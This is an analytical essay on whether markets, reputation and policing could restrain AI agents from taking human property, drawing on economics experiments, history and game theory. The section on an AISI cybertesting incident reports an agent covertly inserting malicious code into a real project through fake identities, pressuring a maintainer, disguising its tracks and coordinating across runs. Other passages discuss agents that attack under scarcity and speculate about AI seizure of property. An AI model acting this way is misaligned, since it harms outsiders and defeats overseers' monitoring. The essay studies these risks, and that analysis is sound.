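Economists have used laboratory experiments to study how people behave without police. In *Anarchy in the Laboratory* (2005), John Duffy and Minseong Kim let people choose whether to produce or to prey on producers, who could spend some of their resources on guarding the rest. Many chose to prey. Groups did better when a player acting as the government could set a common level of defence. Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson, in *An Experimental Investigation of Hobbesian Jungles* (2008), found that groups free to steal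 wasted much effort on theft and defence, but were not as badly off as Hobbes would have predicted. In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (2010), Erik Kimbrough, Vernon Smith and Wilson let players talk, trade and steal in a virtual village. Some groups learned on their own to leave one another's goods alone and grew richer by specialising, but others never did.

These results partly support Hobbes, because secure property made people better off and many groups could not secure it on their own. The groups that succeeded were tiny, and Olson expects agreement to work in groups that small, so their success is little evidence that strangers in a city could do the same.

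Cities that suddenly lost their police provide a rougher test on a larger scale. When Montreal's police walked out for less than a day in October 1969, robbers hit several banks, crowds looted shops and someone shot a provincial policeman dead. Copenhagen went without regular police for much longer after the German occupiers arrested the Danish police in September 1944 and left an improvised watch in their place. According to the Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes, robberies rose from about ten a month in 1943 to over a hundred a month, and thefts reported to insurers rose at least tenfold. Fraud and embezzlement did not increase noticeably. Andenaes's explanation is that an embezzler's victim usually knows who did it, so the offender could not count on escaping even without police.

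War and shortages also encouraged theft in Copenhagen, and most people in both cities still behaved normally. But a minority of robbers can do a lot of damage, and the difference between robbery and embezzlement is hard to explain by shortages alone.

The best long-run estimate is the 16 per cent loss that the economist Paolo Pinotti attributed to the mafia's growth in Apulia and Basilicata. The Italian state remained in both regions but lost its monopoly on violence, so shopkeepers had to pay two protectors, as the villagers did with two bandits. Pinotti's figure therefore measures the cost of shared control over violence, and a complete collapse of the state would presumably cost more.

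### Peace without a sovereign

Trade between countries is evidence that commerce can also restrain predation. Governments trade on an enormous scale, usually keep their trade agreements, and rarely attack or seize each other's ports, although no world government exists to punish the ones that steal. The comparison with individuals is imperfect, because most states have their own armies and many have allies, which leaves them better protected than a shopkeeper without police.

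*Trading with Bandits* (2007), by the economist Peter Leeson, describes a case closer to the shopkeeper's. In nineteenth-century west-central Africa, armed caravans bought rubber, ivory and beeswax from inland villages to sell to Europeans on the coast. The caravans were often strong enough to plunder the villages, and no government would have stopped them. Villagers protected themselves by keeping very little in store. A caravan that found nothing worth taking had to hand over its cloth on credit and come back later for the rubber. It then had a reason to keep the villagers alive, and even to protect them from other raiders, because they could not deliver the rubber they owed if they were killed.

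This worked because the rubber had no value until someone collected it. Villagers could not protect themselves from capture in the same way, and the region had supplied captives to the Atlantic slave trade for centuries.

The timing of the fall in homicide also counts against the simple claim that stronger states caused it. Eisner doubts that stronger courts and policing can explain the fall. Killing became much rarer in the Low Countries, which had no strong central government in the period, while some Italian cities had large police forces for their size and stayed violent. Homicide may be a poor guide to theft, however. A burglar thinks more about punishment than a drunken man with a knife does, so policing could have reduced theft more than it reduced killing.

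Commerce and the state seem to depend on each other more than supporters of either explanation admit. Commerce between strangers needs some protection for goods that are easy to carry off, and even markets that people think of as free have elaborate rules. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite the Chicago Board of Trade, where detailed regulations cover who may trade, when and where. They think modern, impersonal markets could hardly exist without such governance. The state, in turn, needs commerce to fund its police, and a ruler with no merchants or taxpayers to please has less reason to use the police for anyone's benefit but his own.

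Colonial Jamaica had courts, a militia and secure property, but much of that property was people, and strict enforcement of the law kept them enslaved. So a state's monopoly on violence is not enough to make wealth peaceful, because it also matters whose consent the state protects.

### AI agents in lawless simulations

In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Gordon Dai and colleagues put language-model agents in a simulated state of nature, where they had to find food and could farm, trade or rob. At first they robbed one another. Weaker agents then began submitting to stronger ones for protection, until a single agent ruled and most of the rest turned to peaceful work. The close match with Hobbes's theory is a reason for suspicion, because the models had almost certainly learned about Hobbes in training and the researchers had designed the world around his theory.

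In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami gave their agents fewer instructions. The agents moved around a grid, gathered energy and died if they ran out. They could share energy, reproduce or attack one another. They often shared energy when it was plentiful, but when it was very scarce, some of the strongest models attacked in more than 80 per cent of cases. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure, and the share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 per cent when the agents had to cross a deadly zone to reach it.

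Those models are now old, and killing a token on a grid is not strong evidence about killing a person. Still, the experiment suggests that peaceful habits learned in training can depend on abundant resources. It also lends some support to Barnett's view that the threat of deactivation could restrain an agent, since many of these agents gave up their task to avoid being deactivated.

### The attack on a real software project

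An accident provides stronger evidence. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well seven models could break into simulated networks. It had given them internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs in which AISI tested Claude Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

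In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project that had nothing to do with the test. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no harm, but thought harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

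The agent was trying to finish the task, not to enrich itself, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI had not told it to leave outsiders alone. These facts make the incident weaker evidence about what the same model would do in ordinary use. But some runs went wrong even when the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test to find out whether the agent had thought the maintainer was imaginary. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. According to AISI (2026), it attacked just as often when told that the target was a real,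 unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had improved.

### Noticing the crime and finding the culprit

The police can punish a thief only if they notice the theft, trace it to him, find something they can take from him, and are willing to take it. AI agents raise difficulties at each of these steps, though some are less serious than they first appear.

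AISI noticed the attack on 28 July, three days after the activity began, when its general monitoring detected data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It was not monitoring the test itself as it ran. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

An earlier case took far longer to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened, while collecting files for the evaluation group METR.

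It could find the fourth because the record still existed. An agent on a company's servers often leaves a written account of everything it did and much of what it was thinking, which a burglar doesn't. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding another case as serious. A person reading one every five minutes for 2,000 hours a year would need about 380 years to review them. Detection could therefore be better for AIs of roughly human ability than for human criminals, if the AIs' developers keep good logs.

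That advantage disappears if an agent runs on hardware nobody is watching, such as the rented servers in Karnofsky's scenario. It also shrinks if the transcripts mislead their readers. Järviniemi and colleagues think models that give invalid excuses for their actions could be harder to monitor. The agent in the AISI test responded to the risk of exposure by covering its tracks. If the penalty for an attack rises while detection stays poor, agents may respond partly by hiding more carefully.

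### Something to take away

A court can imprison or fine a person. An AI agent has no body to lock up, and another copy can carry on its work. It also usually owns nothing, so it can't pay a fine.

In the shopper example from the first section, a $500 fine meant that stealing the $80 jacket was no longer worth it once the chance of capture reached about 9 per cent. If the thief owns nothing, the shop can only take back the jacket, and stealing is worth it unless the guard catches the thief more than 62 per cent of the time. If the thief has $100 to lose, that threshold drops to about 28 per cent. Property would give AIs something to lose too, which is one of the better arguments for letting them own it.

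Until then, the state can fine the agent's owner, who will then want to keep it under control. That should work reasonably well when the owner is identifiable and solvent, but it would do nothing about an agent that has escaped its owner's control or whose owner hopes to profit from the theft.

Deactivation is the nearest thing to prison for an AI agent. A developer can switch off every copy of a model, a more complete punishment than any court can impose on a family of burglars. That could be a powerful threat to an AI that wants to achieve something over many years. It would do little to deter an agent that cares only about its current task and expects to stop running when the task ends. Deterrence also requires the agent to stay recognisable for long enough to be punished. In Copenhagen, embezzlers behaved themselves partly because their victims knew them, but the agent in the AISI test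 could create a new identity whenever it needed one.

### Enforcers who obey

Tilly observed that no king could govern more than a small territory with his own armed men. He needed lords, magistrates and tax collectors, and any of them might refuse. Police officers and soldiers can still refuse today. With human-level AIs, this favours people, because the officers who would seize a server and the technicians who would turn it off are human.

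People already rely on AIs for part of this work. No human staff could have read all the transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic, and as agents become faster and more numerous, human police will depend more heavily on AI ones. This is safe only if the AI police do not side with the AIs they are watching. AISI's report includes a small warning about this. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts, although AISI had meant the runs to be independent.

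Those agents had the same task, so they had an obvious reason to help each other. An AI whose task was to catch them might have reported them. The example shows that separate AIs can cooperate against the rules without prior arrangement, but not that they usually would.

### Barnett's answer and its gap

Barnett answers that AIs will police one another. People already restrain each other, and he sees no reason why AIs could not. He points out that the rest of society combined could overpower any one person and take everything she owns, yet she does not live in fear of this because the law protects her. He thinks the law could protect humanity from AIs in the same way.

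He doubts that AIs would unite against people, partly because of cost. To save on computing, most AIs would be only as clever as their jobs required, so many might be no cleverer than a person. If somebody did organise a mass seizure of property, the conflict might be between workers and owners, with AIs and people on both sides.

One of Barnett's critics asked who would enforce the contracts, and whether he could answer without begging the question. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Law restrains a thief because the enforcers are willing to act against him. If the enforcers are AIs, Barnett has to explain why they would act on behalf of people. He cannot appeal to the law, because the law would be whatever the AIs chose to enforce. Another critic asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitat.

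Barnett's real answer is the fear of precedent, described in the first section, which makes each AI want property to be safe in general. That fear gives AIs a reason to have laws, but it gives them a reason to include people only if leaving people out would make other AIs feel less safe. The person in his comparison is safe partly because nearly everyone else is in her position and would be alarmed if she were robbed. White Jamaicans had no fear of being enslaved themselves, so the treatment of enslaved people did not alarm them, and they still kept their contracts with each other.

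Olson's theory raises a problem that Barnett does not discuss. The prospect of obsolescence may well make AIs cautious, as he expects, if they live under a law they cannot change. But an AI that controls the police and expects a successor to replace it within a year is like a ruler with little time left, and would gain more by seizing property now than by leaving it to produce revenue later. Many AIs with no common authority would be like competing bandits, each with little reason to leave anything for the others.

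A single AI ruler with a long future would have the stationary bandit's reasons for restraint. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water. But he also notes that hunter-gatherers rarely kept slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own food to justify guarding them. A rancher also has reason to care for his cattle only while they are the best use of the pasture. Later AIs that had a better use for the land and energy would not benefit from preserving human production, so they would have no reason to take less than everything.

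### Why states serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to human governments. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and because citizens can strike or revolt if treated badly enough. If AIs did that work and produced most of the taxable income, a government could neglect its citizens and lose little. This could happen without any AI rebelling or breaking a law. The paper argues that companies and culture could likewise gradually stop serving people, and that each change would make the others harder to reverse.

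The claim fits Tilly's history, in which rulers gave rights to people whose money and obedience they needed. It also fits the view of many political scientists that governments funded by oil need less from taxpayers and are often less answerable to them. Norway, the exception usually cited, was a well-established democracy before it found oil. This suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, at least for some decades.

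Pensioners are harder for Kulveit and colleagues to explain, because modern states spend heavily on people who no longer work or fight. Barnett's forecast of a comfortable human retirement relies on this pattern continuing. But pensioners can vote, and they have children who pay taxes, serve in the police and expect to grow old themselves. If AIs did most of the work and policing, people of every age could be in the pensioners' position, but with no younger relatives in the jobs the state depends on.

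## Reputation in repeated dealings

A party can have a selfish reason to keep its word even where no court or police could force it to. If it cheats a partner today, it loses whatever it would have gained from that partner later. The prospect of this loss helped protect the African villagers who owed rubber to armed caravans.

### When future business is worth more than cheating

Game theorists study this incentive with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or cheat.

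| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player cheats | 5 | 1 |

*What the player gets in each case. The partner faces the same choice.*

Cheating earns more whatever the partner does, so two selfish players who meet only once both cheat. Each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

The calculation changes if they expect to meet again. Suppose each cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. Call the gain from cheating a cooperative partner T, the gain from mutual cooperation R and the gain from mutual cheating P. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next round's gain counts today. A player who always cooperates gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who cheats gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating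 is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or one half. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 and cheating about 5.3.

The discount factor depends on both patience and the chance of another round. Someone who values next year's gain at 95 per cent of this year's, and sees a 5 per cent chance that the partner will be gone by then, has a discount factor of about 0.9. A high discount factor makes cooperation possible but not certain, because two players who expect each other to cheat will both cheat, however patient they are.

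Cooperation is harder to sustain when players know which round is the last. In a ten-round game, nobody can punish cheating in round ten, so both players should cheat then. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in round nine, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) derives a less strict condition for cooperation between players who stick to one general way of playing and do not recalculate as the end approaches. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, they can sustain cooperation if the game has at least three rounds.

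Another remedy is a deposit that a player forfeits by cheating. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) shows that, however long the game lasts, the deposit must be at least as large as the gain from cheating in the last round, which here is 5 minus 3, or 2. An AI agent could offer such a deposit only if it owned something to put down.

### Trade every year or a single seizure

The prize of a conquest can be worth many years of trade. Suppose that trade with a neighbour yields 10 a year, starting now, and that seizing what the neighbour owns yields 150 once. Trading for ever is worth 10/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. That is 200 when δ is 0.95, which makes trade the better choice, but only 100 when δ is 0.9, which makes seizure better. The two are equal when δ is about 0.93. Since δ falls as the relationship becomes more likely to end, a small rise in that likelihood can be enough to make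 seizure the better choice.

Patience favours peace here only because the attacker gains from seizure just once. Suppose instead that the attacker could seize a mine that yields 15 a year to whoever holds it. Seizure would then bring 15 every year, against 10 from trade, and would be better however patient the attacker is.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheated player can retaliate by cheating in every later round, which cuts the other player's gain from 3 to 1. The owner of the mine cannot retaliate this way once he has lost it. He can threaten never to trade with the attacker again, but the attacker would lose only 10 a year and gets more than that from the mine.

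Community enforcement, in which third parties who hear of the seizure refuse to deal with the culprit, may still deter the attacker. If the attacker also earns 20 a year from other partners, and all of them would leave, it would give up 30 a year to gain 15. If those partners don't hear about the seizure, or don't care, the attacker can take the mine and keep their business.

### The Maghribi traders

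The most famous example of community enforcement comes from the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of North African origin who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Historians know them from letters, accounts and court papers left in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. A merchant in Egypt who shipped pepper to Sicily needed an agent there to sell it, and the agent could lie about the price or keep the money. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition, in which an agent who cheated one member could expect to lose the business of the rest.

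*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) uses a simple model to examine the boycott, and *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) explains how the model accounts for the participation of merchants who had lost nothing. An agent whom nobody else will hire has little future business to protect, so he has less to lose by cheating again. Each merchant therefore serves his own interest by joining the boycott and hiring someone with a clean record.

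The letters show how an accusation of dishonesty could hurt a trader. After Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money, he complained that an old business contact was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him. When a merchant in Fustat accused his agent in Tunisia of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed the agent money stopped paying him. A trader in Palermo sold a partner's pepper at a low price, got a better price for his own soon afterwards and shared the gain with the partner, although no law required it.

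Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, read the same papers differently and argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They find that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents, much as European merchants did. They accept that some traders had a network of trusted associates who helped keep one another honest, but say it had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders.

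Greif replied that he had never denied that the traders went to court. In all the sources his critics cited, he counted only four disputes with agents in Jewish courts and none in a Muslim court. The original word for the "court" where someone had spoken against Abūn was *majlis*, which means any hall where people gathered. Greif thinks courts helped reputation work by making misconduct public and settling simple debts.

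A shortage of court cases is hard to interpret, since a court that everyone fears may hear few of them. Edwards and Ogilvie also think the surviving papers are too biased a sample to show how much the law mattered. In *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*, the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein describes a network of close clusters joined by a few bridges, which may suit both sides. Both accept that reputation helped enforce agreements, but it remains unsettled whether it could have done so without courts.

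The traders were also roughly equal and needed one another's services. None of them could have seized the goods of all the rest, so their history is better evidence about fraud than about conquest.

### Judges without police

Gossip becomes less reliable as a community grows. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) begins by showing that reputation can work even if no two merchants ever meet twice, as long as everyone knows what everyone else has done.

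Suppose each side gets 1 from honest trade, but when a merchant cheats an honest partner, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. The next merchant who meets the cheat cheats him in return, which clears his record. A merchant who fails to punish a cheat becomes a target himself. The cheat gains an extra 1 by cheating, but at the next meeting he gets −1 instead of 1, so honesty is worthwhile if his discount factor is at least one half. More generally, if the cheat gets α and the victim loses β, the discount factor must be at least (α − 1)/(1 + β) for honesty to be worthwhile. It must also be at least β/(1 + β), or the cheat would rather cheat again than accept his punishment.

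Keeping everyone informed would be far too expensive in a large community, so the model adds a judge who keeps records. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge to look up the other's record. A merchant who is then cheated can complain, and the judge can award damages. The judge cannot force anyone to pay, but any later partner who asks will learn of an unpaid award. Only merchants who asked beforehand may complain, so each has a reason of his own to make the enquiries that protect everyone. The system works if fees and the trouble of giving evidence are small compared with the profits of trade. It can still work when some judges threaten to damage an honest merchant's reputation unless he pays a bribe.

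Milgrom and colleagues had in mind the fairs of Champagne, which were central to European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and the "law merchant", commercial rules supposedly applied by private judges. But Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs. TOTM's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* notes doubts about whether the law merchant existed as a legal code. The model still shows that a good register can largely replace a police force, at least among people who want to keep trading.

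### Merchants who boycotted rulers

Merchant guilds come closer to the problem of conquest, because they faced rulers who could take their goods. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily doubled the tariff on Jewish traders' imports from 5 to 10 per cent. According to Greif's chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, the Maghribi traders sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and the ruler relented after a year.

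One merchant could not have deterred a ruler from robbing him by threatening to stay away. Suppose a ruler collects 2 a year in tax from each merchant and has a discount factor of 0.9. Losing one merchant forever costs him 20 in present value, so he gains by robbing anyone with goods worth 50. If a hundred merchants would stay away, the same robbery costs him 2,000. Greif argues that a single merchant's threat became weaker as trade grew, because each merchant mattered less to a ruler who had many.

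A boycott also tends to break down, because when most merchants stay away, those who still come are worth more to the ruler. He has good reason to treat them well, so they have good reason to come. Greif concludes that merchants needed a guild that could spread the news of an abuse, call a boycott and punish its own members for breaking it. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018) propose a gentler solution in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*. In their model, merchants have no incentive to break the boycott if the guild demands that the ruler compensate his victims.

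This evidence is encouraging for weak parties, because merchants with no army sometimes made a ruler back down. But those merchants could go elsewhere, and the ruler wanted them back.

### When a cheat no longer needs his partners

In *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1989), the economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff showed how easily such a threat can fail. Many people assumed that governments repay foreign loans to protect their reputation, since a government that defaulted could not borrow again. Suppose a country that depends on coffee borrows after bad harvests and repays after good ones. If it owes 100 after a good harvest, it could refuse to pay, put the money in a foreign bank and withdraw it after the next bad harvest. If it needed more protection, it could buy insurance and pay for it in advance. It would then be at least as safe as before and owe nothing.

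Lenders who foresee this will not lend, so reputation alone cannot support any lending. Something else must deter default, such as courts that can seize the country's assets abroad. The result assumes that banks and insurers will deal honestly with a country known to have defaulted. If they all turned it away, the fear of losing its reputation would again deter default.

An AI that took people's property would be in the defaulter's position if it could get what people used to supply from somewhere else. AIs of roughly human ability could not, because they would still need human technicians and customers. Later AIs might buy the same services from other AIs, or use stolen factories to supply their own.

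### How language models play repeated games

The discount factor formula implies that a selfish player should cooperate when another round is likely and cheat otherwise. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested this with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In most of their tournaments, two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten fixed strategies played one another, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. The models were told the probability that each round would be the last.

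| Chance that each round is the last | Can cooperation pay? | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Yes | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | Yes | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | No | 2% | 96% |

*Cooperation rates from Payne and Alloui-Cros. Cooperation can pay if the chance of another round is at least one half.*

The Google model behaved much as the theory predicts. In the shortest games it went from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while the OpenAI model kept cooperating and had died out by the third phase. Each tournament ran only once and both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about the two companies, but they are better evidence that a model can be cooperative in one setting and ruthless in another simply because the games are shorter.

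Later experiments are mostly consistent with this. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where agents could gossip about one another, most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.99. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the chance of another round between 0.70 and 0.95 in a game of trust. Most models' earnings peaked at about 0.925, an average of 13 rounds, and longer games helped some models and hurt others.

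*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models playing the same partner repeatedly cooperated about equally whether the chance of another round was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. This is consistent with the theory, because the payoffs in the paper's prisoner's dilemma put the threshold for sustaining cooperation at one half, and all three values are above it.

Some of the earliest tests used games with a fixed length. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and poorly in games that require coordination. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models, mostly in games with a known length of ten rounds. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, while Gemini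 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played games that always stopped after fifteen rounds. The models did not know this, and they cooperated about nine times in ten right to the end.

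Gemini's sudden change in round ten is a very small example of the waiting strategy in Karnofsky's scenario. Its earlier conduct would have given a partner no warning. Opus might be a safer partner at the end of a relationship, though Affonso cannot rule out that it failed to reason backwards from the last round. The most advanced models he tested also played each combination of game and opponent only once.

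Models seem worse at community enforcement than at dealing repeatedly with one partner. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four games and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved. The models achieved 7 per cent in single games and 59 per cent in repeated games with the same partner. When partners changed every round but could see each other's records, they achieved 32 per cent. This fell to 23 per cent when the records also covered the partners' earlier partners, although that information should help a model tell a cheat from a player who was punishing a cheat. The models did best, at 80 per cent, with contracts that included enforceable payments.

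People also seem to cooperate more with a fixed partner than with changing ones. Human players did so in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), but the language models as a group cooperated slightly less with a fixed partner.

### Copies, successors and short lives

People naturally have much of what reputation depends on. A merchant has one face and one lifetime, remembers who cheated him, and usually hopes to be in business next year. An AI agent has a lasting identity, a memory of past dealings, and a stake in future ones only if someone provides them.

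A cheat that can change identity, like the agent in the AISI test, has no reputation to lose. Markets could deal with this by requiring every agent to carry a verified identity, or by refusing credit to newcomers. A new agent might then have to trade honestly at a low profit for months before anyone trusted it with much, which would make a good reputation expensive to replace. Honest newcomers would face the same months of low profit.

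Copies make identity harder to define, but they could also make punishment much stronger. If one copy of a model commits fraud, a customer has good reason to suspect every other copy, because they share the same weights. Suppose the fraud brings in 150, and 10,000 copies each have future business worth 100. If all the customers leave, the copies lose a million in total. But the copy that committed the fraud loses only 100 itself, so the larger loss deters it only if it cares about what happens to the others.

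Memory is the easiest requirement to meet, since an agent can keep perfect records of every deal. But an operator can delete those records, and then the agent no longer knows whom to reward or punish. Its partners may still remember how it behaved, so it can keep a bad reputation even after its own records are gone.

Replacement by newer versions is a greater problem, because one version's reputation may be a poor guide to how the next will behave. During 2026 Anthropic's Opus models went from version 4.6 to version 5.5. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent. Cooperation varied less among frontier Claude models, between 69 and 72 per cent, so a family of models can keep a consistent character if its training stays consistent.

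The prospect of replacement also shortens an agent's horizon. In the example where seizure brings 150 once, even a perfectly patient agent would choose seizure over trade if it had a 10 per cent chance of being retired each year and cared only about what it received before then. An agent whose successor shared its aims would still care what happened after its retirement. It might be more patient than any person, because it need not grow old and might care about results centuries away. Developers could lengthen an agent's horizon by promising to keep a well-behaved model running or to honour its wishes after retirement, provided the agent believed them.

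A company can also supply the lasting identity that its agents lack. Customers trust a bank even though its clerks come and go. The bank loses business if a clerk steals, so it watches its clerks. For AIs of roughly human ability, this may be the most practical form of reputation. This arrangement fails if the company loses control of the agent, or if the company itself expects to gain by cheating.

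In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, podcast host Daniel Filan suggested that reputation might be enough for small, repeated trades between people and AIs. Salib replied that commerce without law tends to stay within small, close communities, where the same people make modest deals again and again. He also warned that if both sides know trade will soon stop benefiting them, they can reason backwards from that point and fight now. He thinks a very distant or uncertain end would matter much less.

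### Inspecting a model before trusting it

Merchants judged an agent by his record because they could not directly know his intentions. People can look inside an AI model, at least in principle, and if they could read its intentions, they could detect that it meant to cheat before it did.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that computer programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even if they will never meet again and no one else is watching. Suppose two such programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each contains the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise cheat". Both cooperate, and neither owner can gain by submitting a different program, because the other owner's program would then cheat.

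Language models are much harder to read than such programs. A buyer could check that two copies have identical weights, but they might still behave differently because of their instructions or memories. To find out whether a model will keep a promise, an inspector would have to understand what its billions of weights do, which researchers only partly understand. The inspector would also need to know that the same model will later act, and that nobody will retrain it in between.

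The companies that run AIs of roughly human ability have access to their weights, so even partial inspection might reveal a model that behaves well only until the last round. Later AIs that owned their hardware could refuse to let people inspect them. They might still inspect one another, which would make promises among AIs more reliable but would not make their promises to people easier to check.

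### Whether AIs would fear the precedent

If people could no longer punish AIs that took human property, their safety would depend on how other AIs responded. Barnett expects other AIs to oppose the theft because they would fear setting a precedent for robbing AIs that become obsolete.

One critic objected that this ignores the problem of collective action. The critic argued that an AI that can get away with a theft will conclude that its own crime barely changes the general rule, so it may as well steal before others do. Barnett answered by distinguishing individual theft from taking everything from a whole class of owners. The law would deal with individual thieves, as it does now. Dispossessing a whole class would require many AIs to act together, and they would have to consider what rule they were establishing.

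That answers the objection for lone thieves. Whether AIs would reject a joint seizure depends on how likely they think they are to be next. Suppose an AI owns property worth 100 and would receive 5 from the seizure of human wealth. If the seizure raises its own chance of losing everything by 10 percentage points, it loses 10 on average and should oppose the plan. If the chance rises by only 2 points, it loses 2 and should join in. The deterrent would be weaker still if the danger were far off, because the gain comes now.

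The AIs could keep that chance low by drawing a clear line between people and AIs. Medieval rulers drew similar lines between groups of merchants. The Sicilian ruler raised the tariff only for Jewish traders, and two attacks on the Genoese quarter in Constantinople left the other Italian merchants unharmed. In Greif's analysis, robbing some merchants could even make the others safer, because the ruler then depended more on taxes from those who remained. By the same logic, AIs that had seized human property might value their remaining trading partners more, and each AI might know this.

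Barnett suggests that AIs might see humanity as the first of many generations and themselves as later ones, and so treat the robbery of people as a threat to every ageing model. This is possible, particularly if AIs inherit human ideas about property. But a young worker who protects pensions expects to become a pensioner, whereas an AI can expect to become obsolete but not human, which gives it an obvious reason to distinguish robbing people from robbing older models.

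Taking human property would set a more alarming precedent for other owners if people and AIs held their wealth in the same form. If both owned shares in the same companies, under the same rules and in the same registers, AIs that cancelled the human shares would show that a majority can cancel anyone's. Separate rules for human property would make it easier to take without frightening the other owners.

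## What protects the weak when the gap in power is large

A boycott could frighten the ruler of Sicily because he wanted the merchants back. People who can neither hurt a stronger party nor sell it anything cannot make such a threat, and philosophers have long doubted whether property rules would protect them at all.

### Hobbes, Hume and Hart

Hobbes's case for government in *Leviathan* rests on a rough equality between people. Even the weakest person, he wrote, can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining others in the same danger. He also saw that joining forces can hurt the weak. Without a government to protect them, people who plant a good field should expect others to come "with forces united" and take their crop, and perhaps their freedom or their lives.

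In *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people, but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. The laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, he thought, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing against our wishes: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Hume believed that justice exists because it is useful, and that the strong would gain nothing by restraining themselves toward creatures who could not retaliate.

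This is a claim about obligation, but Hume also described how people had behaved. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over "Indians" had tempted them to imagine themselves in this position, and that they had thrown off humanity as well as justice. He was more hopeful about women. Men in many countries had reduced them to something like slavery and were strong enough to keep them there if united, but he thought women could usually charm enough men to break the alliance.

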